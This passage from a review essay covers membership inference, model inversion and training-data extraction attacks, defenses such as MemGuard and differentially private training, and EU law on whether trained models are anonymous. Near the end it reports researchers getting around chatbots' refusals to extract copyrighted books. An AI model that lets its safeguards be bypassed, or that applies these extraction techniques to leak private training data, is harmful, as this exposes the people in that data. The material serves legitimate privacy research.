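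However, the main result is weaker than it sounds. For 24 of the 61 pairs, the original papers didn't report enough to judge overfitting, so those pairs could not have passed, however well the attack worked. Others failed narrowly. For example, RMIA, the attack that needs only a few reference models, produced no false positives against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a gap of 7.5 points. That classifier was 92.4% accurate, about two points short of the review's requirement, which is based on a record of 99.5%. Many organizations use models further from the record than this one.

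The condition on cost is the hardest to defend. Jebreel and colleagues reason that an attack is disproportionate if it costs as much as training the target, and they treat any attack that needs two or more extra models as too expensive. That makes sense when the target took months to train. But training the 256 models for the CIFAR-10 experiments took about 29 hours on the team's own equipment, which any insurer could afford. An attacker would compare the price of the attack with the value of the information, regardless of what the hospital spent on training.

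### The membership paradox

The review's remaining condition concerns the training data. Jebreel and colleagues believe this condition limits membership inference no matter how good the attacks become, because of what they call the "membership paradox".

1. If the training data cover only part of a population, the attacker can't be sure that a finding concerns Maria, because other people may share everything the attacker knows about her. She can plausibly deny whatever the attacker infers.
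2. If the training data cover the whole population, as a national census does, everybody is a member and the attack has nothing to discover.
3. So membership inference cannot reveal a confidential fact with certainty unless membership was already obvious.

The first premise is true of short records, such as an age, a sex and a postcode, which many people share. An attacker who knows only those has not singled anyone out. But no two people have the same chest scan or DNA profile. The attack may still wrongly flag Maria's scan because it resembles one in the training data. Such false positives have little to do with how much of the population the hospital covered, and researchers can measure how often they happen.

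The second premise holds only if the attacker knows who belongs to the population, as with a census, where everyone knows who should be included. But suppose a clinic treats every person with HIV in a town and trains a model on all of them to predict which drugs will stop working. The data cover the whole population, but nobody outside the clinic has a list of the people in it, so an attacker who learns that someone's record was used in training also learns that the person has HIV.

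Completeness doesn't matter much in this case. If the clinic treats only half of the town's HIV patients, a correct finding that Maria's record was in the data still shows that she has HIV, because everyone in the data does. The missing half affects only what an attacker can conclude about people who are not in the data, since they may have HIV too. Jebreel and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that revealing membership in a dataset from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction program, can violate privacy by itself, and they use HIV as an example in their introduction. But the paradox is about confidential attributes that vary between members, so it doesn't apply to this case.

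Revealing that someone was in a model's training data is most dangerous when everyone in that data shares a condition, as with a model that predicts how patients will respond to a treatment. A classifier that diagnoses HIV also has to learn from people without HIV, so membership in its training data proves little. For most of the datasets in the review, which contain things like digits, trucks and traffic signs, membership reveals nothing that anyone would want to hide.

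The argument also assumes that an inference must be nearly certain to threaten anyone. Jebreel and colleagues ask for 95% precision, by analogy with the usual threshold in statistics. A high bar is reasonable for a public accusation, and credible deniability gives people considerable protection. If only a quarter of flagged people are members, a blackmailer has little leverage over them.

Insurers, though, set prices using probabilities. Suppose that membership means having HIV, that treatment costs an insurer 10,000 euros a year, and that one customer in a hundred is a member. Before the attack, the expected cost of Maria's treatment is 100 euros a year. If the attack in the base-rate table flags her, it rises to about 2,500. An insurer that could legally act on this would raise premiums for her and for the three-quarters of flagged customers who were never in the data, so low precision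 in this case spreads the harm to more people. The review accepts that uncertain findings can provide leads, but it gives them little weight.

### People the averages miss

Some results in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* support those who worry about leakage. At the strict setting, the attack caught an average of 0.2% of members when the classifiers had measures against overfitting. But 401 of the 50,000 images were much more exposed in at least one of the 12 runs. In such a run, the attack caught the image in at least half of the 128 classifiers trained on it and never flagged it in the 128 that were not. If those images were patients' records, the 0.2% average would badly understate those patients' risk. No image was this exposed in all 12 runs, so a hospital would struggle to say in advance which patients were most at risk.

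Hospital records may also be more exposed than photographs. The closest evidence is a result listed in a review by Jebreel and colleagues. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the LiRA attack identified 33% of the Texas hospital patients in a classifier's training data, compared with 4% of the shoppers in a similar test. On the hospital data, its precision would be 97% if one candidate in ten were in the training data and 77% if one in a hundred were. Jebreel and colleagues count this attack as reliable, but they could not judge whether the classifier was overfitted because its accuracy figures were missing.

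The Texas hospital classifier was probably overfitted. In two other studies of the same records, the classifiers were 29 and 47 points more accurate on their training patients than on new ones. Predicting one of 100 procedures from these records is hard, and the best accuracy the review found was 57%. Better training might reduce the leakage, as it did for photographs, but the LiRA re-test did not include the Texas data.

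The review reports fewer results for other medical and financial data. One attack on a classifier trained on hepatitis patients' data produced no false positives but identified only one of the patients. The same attack reached 90% precision on bank customers' credit records when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members.

Jebreel's team argues that sensitive fields need accurate models, and that accurate models leak least. This is a good argument where data are plentiful, but a hospital with 300 patients who have a rare disease cannot collect 30,000, and it may reasonably use an overfitted model if nothing better exists. The team concedes that leakage can return when data are scarce, when classes are rare, or when the training patients differ from the people the attacker compares them with. It adds that someone who can see the model's internal workings may learn more than someone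 who can only send queries.

Attacks also get better, as LiRA's large gains over the original shadow-model attack showed. A hospital can't recall a model that outsiders have already downloaded, so it has to consider attacks that may be developed over the next decade as well as current ones.

All these measurements come from models that researchers trained themselves, mostly on public datasets. We can infer little from them about how much a bank's or hospital's working system leaks, and nothing about how often anyone exploits it. The best-known leaks, including those from pooled gene frequencies and Netflix ratings, were demonstrations by researchers. Misuse would be hard to detect, because Maria would see a higher premium but not the queries that led to it.

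### When does the law count a model as anonymous?

European data protection law covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, a hospital can share it without following those rules.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concludes that regulators must judge each model separately rather than assume that trained models are not personal data. Veale, Binns and Edwards described that assumption as the conventional view in 2018. The board reasons that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal that data. Its footnotes cite the paper by Veale's team, the face reconstructions by Fredrikson's and Zhang's teams, and the membership attacks by Shokri's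 and Carlini's teams.

A model designed to supply personal data about the people it was trained on can never count as anonymous. The opinion's example is a generator tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. For any other model, such as a hospital's classifier, to count as anonymous, the developer has to show an insignificant probability that somebody could extract training subjects' personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

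Regulators judge these probabilities by considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used", in the words of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This includes means available to the developer and to anyone else who might obtain the model, even without permission. They also consider how unusual the training records are, what other information an attacker could find, how much time and money that would take, and how the technology is developing. A classifier that anyone can download may therefore need greater resistance to attack than one that only a hospital's employees can use.

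This test supports each side of the scientific dispute on different points. Jebreel and colleagues cite the same part of the GDPR to support their condition on cost, and they are right that the law doesn't require protection against attacks that nobody would plausibly pay for. But under the opinion, the probability must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average probability is not enough if a few patients are badly exposed. The opinion also counts probabilistic extraction, and it treats a statistical guess about a person as personal data even if the guess is wrong.

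The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", which leaves regulators a lot of discretion. But it places the burden of proof on the developer, who should document the steps against overfitting, any use of differential privacy, and who tested the model, and against which attacks. Passing a test counts only as evidence of resistance to the attacks in that test. If a regulator finds the documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its GDPR obligations.

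### The argument over the definition in 2026

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would change the definition of personal data. Under the wording quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, information would not be personal for an organization that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. It would not become personal merely because a later recipient might have such means. A software company that received the hospital's model and had no way to extract anything about Maria could then argue that the model was anonymous in its hands, even if an insurer could extract something from the same file.

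The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they said the change would narrow the concept further than the courts had and might encourage organizations to look for loopholes.

The member states have sided with them on this point. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data.

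The same position would make it easier to train models. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would let developers use personal data for AI without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many already rely on this basis, although lawyers have disputed it. The article would help to settle whether the hospital may train its classifier on Maria's scan, but not whether the trained classifier still contains her personal data. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

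## What protects the training data, and what does it cost?

The easiest defense is based on the claim that small outputs are safe. For example, a hospital can leave its classifier unchanged and show outsiders only the few most likely diagnoses, rounded probabilities, or just the label. Other defenses change how the classifier learns, and those with a proof of privacy usually make it less accurate.

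### Altering the confidence values

Doctors may need the probabilities, so *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposes distorting them instead of hiding them. The hospital trains its own membership attack as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each query, a program searches for small changes to the probabilities so that the stand-in cannot detect whether the record is a member. The probabilities must still add up to one, and the most likely diagnosis must stay the same. The program applies the changes to only some queries, chosen at random, to keep the average distortion within a limit the hospital sets. The attacker's classifier will differ from the stand-in, but changes that work against one classifier often work against others.

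MemGuard needs no retraining and never changes a predicted label. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of existing attacks more than competing defenses did for the same amount of distortion.

### Attacks that need only the label

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that an attacker can do without the confidence values. The attacker adds random noise to Maria's scan many times and counts how often the classifier still answers "pneumonia". Training tends to push a record away from the boundary where the label changes, so a member's label usually survives larger disturbances. For a two-class logistic regression, the distance to that boundary carries exactly the same information as the confidence p:

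distance = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (length of the weight vector)

The numerator of this fraction is the log-odds score that LiRA uses. Deep networks follow the rule only roughly, but closely enough for the attack to work.

The table shows how often each attack correctly identified membership when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. The simplest attack guesses that a record was a member whenever the classifier labels it correctly. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record.

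| Records | Flag correct labels | Confidence attack | Confidence attack against MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location check-ins | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50%, no better than chance, but had no effect on the label-only attack. The 50% should have looked suspicious because a confidence vector includes the predicted label, and an attacker using only that label would still have been right for 74% of the Texas patients. The confidence attack did so badly because the attacker had tuned it on models without MemGuard.

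For images, the attacker can use a more precise method. They start from an image with a different label and move it towards Maria's scan for as long as the label stays different, which finds a nearby point on the boundary. On CIFAR-10, matching the confidence attack this way took about 2,500 queries per photograph, which cost about 25 cents.

Choquette-Choo's team also tested a standard measure against overfitting, training a CIFAR-10 classifier on shifted copies of each photograph. This raised the classifier's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence attack. But it strengthened an attack that queried the same shifted copies, because the classifier had learned those too.

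Hiding the confidence values still helps somewhat. The targets in these tests were small and mostly overfitted, and average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attacker can identify members with confidence. *OSLO* (2024) reports that the earlier label-only attacks needed many queries and identified few members at low false-positive rates. A hospital whose users need only a label loses nothing by withholding the confidence values, but it can't count on this to protect its patients, and it is useless once somebody can download the model.

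### Training with noise

Differentially private training limits what the model itself retains. The usual method is DP-SGD, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) described it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*.

1. Pick a random group of patients, for example by giving each a 1% chance of selection.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each patient.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
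4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve noise with a spread of σ × C in every direction, and divide by the group size.
5. Change the parameters accordingly, add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Suppose C is 3, σ is 4, and Maria's unusual scan produces a gradient of length 12. Clipping shrinks it to 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 12, so nobody could pick out her contribution. But if 600 patients each contribute a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, their total of 600 is far larger than the noise. The classifier can therefore learn patterns that many patients share, though it mostly loses those found in only one patient.

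Training takes thousands of steps, and each leaks a little information about the data. With noise of σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data and 10,000 steps, the best earlier method of adding up this leakage gave ε = 9.34. Abadi's team used a tighter proof to show that the same training, with no change to the noise or the resulting model, satisfies ε = 1.26.

These figures use a slightly relaxed definition, which adds a small number δ to the limit on each probability. Abadi's team set δ at one in 100,000. δ should be well below one divided by the number of patients, because otherwise a procedure that published one random patient's whole record could qualify as private.

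### What the guarantee rules out

A membership attack divides all the models that training could produce into those for which the attacker says "Maria was in the data" and those for which the attacker says she was not. Applying the definition to the first group gives the limit that *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) states:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 0, the attack can succeed at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or 0.27%, of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 × 0.1%, or 298%. No rate can exceed 100%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at this setting. The guarantee still limits an attacker who needs to be nearly certain, since at a false-positive rate of 0.001% the attack can succeed at most 3% of the time.

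The rates here refer to repeated training runs with and without Maria, not to the share of patients an attacker identifies. So the limit applies to the most unusual patient as well as the average one.

Measured leakage is often far below the proven limit, because the proof covers an attacker much stronger than any insurer. Abadi's team assumed an attacker who controls all the other training records. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that their guarantee would hold even if the developer published every intermediate model as well as the last one. A real outsider usually sees only the final model, after later training steps have obscured the effects of earlier ones. The proof must also hold for the worst possible record, whose gradient reaches the clipping threshold at every step and resembles nobody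 else's, but few patients have records like that.

### What the noise does to accuracy

Clipping and noise both make learning harder. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) measured the noise in a network trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. The noise was 17 times as large as the useful part of the gradient with groups of 256 images, but with groups of 4,096 the useful part was 1.75 times as large as the noise.

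De and colleagues improved on earlier results partly by using large groups. They also averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping, so the copies caused no additional privacy loss. The table's accuracies on new images come from Abadi's team for 2016, De and colleagues for 2022, and *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) for 2025. JFT-4B is a very large collection of photographs. A dash marks a setting without a comparable result.

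| Year | Task | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same approach without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Handwritten digits | None | – | 97% | 98.3% |
| 2016 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 73% | 80% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8% | 81.4% | – |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | – |
| 2022 | ImageNet | None | – | 32.4% | – |
| 2022 | ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
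| 2025 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | – | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 2025 | ImageNet | None | – | 38.1% | – |

Private training lowers accuracy by only a couple of percentage points when the model has good pretraining, but the loss is still severe without it. On CIFAR-10, classifiers without pretraining reach about 94% accuracy when trained ordinarily and little more than 50% when trained privately at ε = 1.

Progress on that harder problem has been slow. Hudişteanu and colleagues give 39.2% accuracy as the best ImageNet result without pretraining. The record may be somewhat higher, because Shanmugam and colleagues credit a different method, DiSK, with the best published figure. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but its guarantee protects only the images, not their labels, which in a hospital's data would be the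 diagnoses.

The 2022 figures are also slightly too favorable, because De's team tried many training settings on the same private images and did not count the privacy loss from choosing among them.

Medical images are harder than these benchmarks. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) tested private training on 35,126 photographs of retinas, graded for diabetic eye disease. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 0.69 at ε = 1, 0.81 at ε = 8 and 0.84 without privacy, where guessing gives 0.5. At ε = 8, the private network scored only 0.03 below the non-private version. But the best known classifier for this task scores 0.95, so a hospital that used the private network instead would give up 0.14.

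Private training has done better on chest X-rays, reaching an AUC of 0.86 at ε = 1 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. The techniques that helped De's team so much on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on both kinds of medical image.

### Is the public data really public?

The best figures depend on images that the guarantee does not cover. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini, as cited by Mokhtari and colleagues, have questioned how far such results apply to sensitive data. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist of everyday photographs, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned most of what it needs for CIFAR-10. In an extreme case reported by Mokhtari's team, a network pretrained on two billion images from the web classified CIFAR-10 photographs very well without training on any of them, which amounts to ε = 0. The same network did no better than chance on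 the retinal images.

The other objection is that the "public" data may be personal. A collection gathered from the web can include family photographs that people posted for their friends. If a hospital pretrains a model on that collection without noise and then trains it privately on patients' scans, the privacy guarantee covers the patients but not the people in the photographs.

Membership inference is arguably a minor concern for those photographs, because anyone can already find them and being in a web collection reveals nothing embarrassing. That argument is weaker for a photograph that its owner has since deleted, because the network may still retain details of it. Mokhtari's team accepts that legal or ethical reasons may rule out using such collections, and recommends also reporting results obtained without public data.

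### Defenses without a proof

Because noise reduces accuracy, researchers have proposed many defenses that seem to resist known attacks but offer no guarantee. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr retested five of them on CIFAR-10 and found far more leakage than the usual tests had shown.

Part of the problem is that these tests average an attack's success over many people. A defense that published whether Maria was in the training data, but revealed nothing about anybody else, would give her no privacy. Yet in a test on 50,000 people, the attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points.

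Ordinary training shows a milder version of this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure each photograph's exposure separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time.

Training 20,000 models for every defense is impractical, so the researchers used "canaries", test records that stand in for the most exposed ones. They gave 500 photographs random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. They put each canary in a random half of 64 training sets and ran the attack only on the canaries. On ordinary classifiers, the canaries were about as exposed as the most exposed real photograph.

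The other problem was testing defenses with weak attacks. HAMP, one of the five defenses, scrambles the model's confidence values. Against HAMP, LiRA identified only 2.1% of ordinary members of the training set, but a simple attack that uses only the predicted labels identified nearly three times as many.

Testing SELENA required different canaries. SELENA trains several networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on their predictions. For each photograph, it uses only the predictions of networks that did not train on it. But CIFAR-10 contains pairs of nearly identical photographs. If one of a pair is mislabeled, a network that trained on it but not on the other can predict the wrong label for the other, and the final network then trains on that prediction. The attack detected 13.8% of mislabeled canaries without near-copies, and 52.7% when near-copies could be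 present.

The most surprising failure was a method whose final network trains only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the safest in the usual test, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries. Across the five defenses, the canary tests measured from two to more than 50 times as much leakage as the usual average-based tests.

Aerni's team compared these defenses with DP-SGD, which they ran with so little noise that its privacy guarantee was meaningless. One version was at least 88% accurate with an ε above 3,000, and another was 91% accurate with an ε above 100 million. HAMP was slightly less accurate than the 88% version and leaked ten times as much. Defenses about as accurate as the 91% version leaked at least 5.5 times as much. DP-SGD stopped giving reasonable protection at around 92% accuracy, which the team links to Feldman's argument that the last few points of accuracy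 require memorization.

A hospital that can't train with a meaningful ε should therefore still consider clipping and a little noise. But the evidence for this comes from attacks known in 2024 and tested on one collection of photographs, and a better attack might reverse it. The same caution applies to the measures against overfitting and the pretraining that weakened LiRA in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Deleting the most exposed records doesn't solve the problem, because records that were previously safe then become exposed (the onion effect).

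### Auditing a model

An audit uses the limit on membership attacks in reverse. If an attack reaches certain rates on a canary, the real ε must be large enough to allow them:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose that δ is negligible and an attack recognizes a canary in 50% of the models trained on it and 0.1% of the others. Then ε is at least ln(500), or about 6.2. If the hospital had claimed ε = 1, its proof or its software must contain a mistake. Mokhtari's team says such mistakes are easy to make, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* develops audits to find them in software libraries.

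Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% on one canary takes thousands of trained models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) credits Steinke and colleagues with a method that needs only one model. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model, and guesses which canaries were included. If the training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess has at most an e^ε / (1 + e^ε) chance of being right, which is 73% at ε = 1. An auditor who got 95 of 100 guesses right could say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2.

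One-run audits often give figures that are too low, partly because canaries in the same model interfere with one another. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) notes that two earlier versions missed the true ε even in an idealized setting. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that audits can also measure leakage from models with no formal guarantee, so the method is still useful to a hospital that trained without noise. But an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage. A low result may mean that the model is safe, or that the auditor chose a weak attack or the wrong canaries.

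### Which attacks does each defense address?

Revealing less of a model's output makes membership inference harder, but not impossible. It can also hide the confidence scores that model inversion usually relies on, though the BREP-MI attack needs only labels. Keeping the parameters secret blocks Haim et al.'s reconstruction attack. MemGuard defends only against black-box membership inference.

Measures against overfitting reduce membership inference and the part of attribute inference that depends on a person's own record. They should also hinder reconstruction, because the model memorizes less detail that an attacker could recover. They do little against inversion, which mainly relies on what the images in a class have in common.

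Differential privacy limits membership inference when ε is small, and it limits exact reconstruction even when ε is fairly large. If an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing Maria's full record from a model trained without it, training on her record at ε = 8 makes that chance at most 2,981 times as high, or about three in a million, plus δ. An attacker who already knows most of her record starts with a much higher chance of guessing the rest, so the limit protects Maria less.

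The guarantee limits only how much Maria's own record helps an attacker infer her attributes. Hiding a pattern that many patients share takes enough noise to make the model too inaccurate to use, as in the warfarin study.

Model inversion is harder to protect against when a class contains several images of one person. Standard DP-SGD protects each image separately, and the privacy losses add up. If a face recognition system trains on seven photographs of Maria at ε = 1, the guarantee for Maria is only about ε = 7, which allows her photographs to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1,100. The chest X-ray collection that Mokhtari's team used has the same problem, with 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. A developer can instead treat all of a person's images as a single record, but must then add more noise for the same ε.

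## Which lessons held for language models?

A language model is, in a sense, a classifier with very many classes. Its input is text, and its classes are tokens, the words and fragments of words in its vocabulary. It gives each token a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the same logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the model again.

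If this resemblance matters, the research on classifiers supports four predictions:

1. Large models store rare examples even when they do well on new text.
2. Membership inference gets harder as the training data grow and the model sees each example fewer times.
3. Small, repeated or sensitive datasets are at greater risk.
4. A model can help someone guess a person's traits without having memorized anything about that person.

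The predictions about membership and traits have largely come true. Large models store individual passages, but mostly ones that are common on the web. Evidence on small, sensitive datasets is limited.

### Whole books inside a model

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with *The Secret Sharer*. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), that paper counted a string as memorized if a model given the first half produced the second half as its most likely continuation. In 2021 Carlini and others published the first extraction of training text from a large language model, and in 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr extracted training text from an early version of ChatGPT. Estimates of how much models memorize varied widely, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 10% of training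 sequences.

These averages hide large differences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured 200 books separately in 14 models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words:

p = P(token 51) × P(token 52) × … × P(token 100)

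Each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens. Their product, p, is usually tiny. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, and they repeated the test every ten characters through each book.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Yet it had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers got it to generate a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book. The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that reach a given probability.

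| Model | Harry Potter, p ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. To check that the method detected memorization rather than lucky guesses, the team ran it on books published after Llama's training and on Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the threshold except boilerplate and famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which probably appeared elsewhere in the models' training data.

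### Rare text or repeated text?

According to the long-tail argument, an accurate classifier has to fit lone examples of rare subgroups. Harry Potter is not a lone example, because people quote it all over the web. By Feldman's score, any one copy of the book would hardly count as memorized, because the model could learn the text from the other copies. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that models with three billion parameters had to be trained on a passage repeatedly before they memorized it.

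Memorization does not always require repetition, though. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of varying rarity. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations. They tended to appear later in training, when the models had apparently become more efficient at memorizing. The largest model, with 57 million parameters, learned some sequences after one presentation.

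So the first prediction is right that models can generalize well and still store particular passages, but wrong about which passages outsiders can most easily recover. An email signature repeated under 500 messages is probably easier to recover than a confession Maria posted once in a forum.

### Memorized or merely predictable?

A model can complete "Once upon a" without having memorized any particular story. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages the model was trained on with 5,000 from articles written after its training.

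| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | Rate explained by predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorization at ten tokens was therefore predictable text. The true share may be higher, because newer articles cover newer events, which may make them harder to predict. At 50 tokens, predictability explains very little of it.

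Morris's team is more skeptical of extraction as evidence of memorization. A model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, so producing a string does not prove that the model stored it. In the team's tests, small models trained on enough text completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Cooper and colleagues answer that extraction is good evidence whenever the model assigns a passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text. The findings are compatible if repetition is what makes text recoverable, because Morris's team had carefully removed duplicates from its data.

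The 2026 study also distinguishes what a model has stored from what anyone could extract from it. In Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages that were more probable than any original passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% lay in passages that an attacker could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

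### Commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards on four commercial systems. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, neither of which refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After getting around their safeguards, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter.

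These are the best single runs, with different settings for each system, so they cannot be used to rank the four models. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The tests took place in August and September 2025, so they do not show how well the safeguards of late 2026 work.

### Personal details

Books make good test material because researchers have the full text, but a model that reproduces a Harry Potter novel doesn't expose anyone's private information. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. When given the text that came before each item, the model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, or about 66, while the model with 160 million parameters completed 2.7%.

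Some of these addresses may have been guessable. An email address often contains its owner's name, which may well appear just before it in the text, so a fair test would also include addresses absent from the model's training data. Imputation raised the same problem for attribute inference.

Attackers do not always need to know the surrounding text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) collected 5,000 replies from GPT-J-6B, an open model, using prompts that named nobody. On average, the 5,000 replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails that was in the model's training data. The study checked each address against the archive because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

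These disclosures are mild because the details came from public collections. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) warns against applying leakage rates for email addresses and phone numbers to medical, financial or government records.

### How much can a model hold?

Morris's team estimated the total capacity of a model by training it on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model gives higher probabilities to the strings it has stored, and a compression program can use those probabilities to encode the strings in fewer bits. If a string takes 100 bits to encode this way, the model has stored the other 604.

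The researchers added up these savings for larger and larger datasets. The total rose until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

This figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged, and got at least 2 bits per parameter in one case.

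Even at the highest estimate, a large model can store only a tiny part of its training data. Llama 3 8B has eight billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could hold about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token. But a good language model can compress a novel of 500,000 characters to roughly 500,000 bits, so the same capacity could hold more than 50,000 novels if the model stored nothing else. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular person's text wasn't memorized.

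### Membership attacks on ordinary training data

The usual membership attacks do little better than guessing on data from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on copies of Pythia models saved partway through training. The attacks had to distinguish passages a model had already seen (members) from passages it had yet to see (non-members). The order of the passages was random, so the two groups did not otherwise differ. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, every attack had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The samples were too small to rule out a very slight signal.

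Earlier papers had reported much better results, largely because of a mistake in their benchmarks. Researchers rarely had a random sample of text that a developer had left out of training, so they put together a substitute afterwards. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack can do well by distinguishing older events from recent ones.

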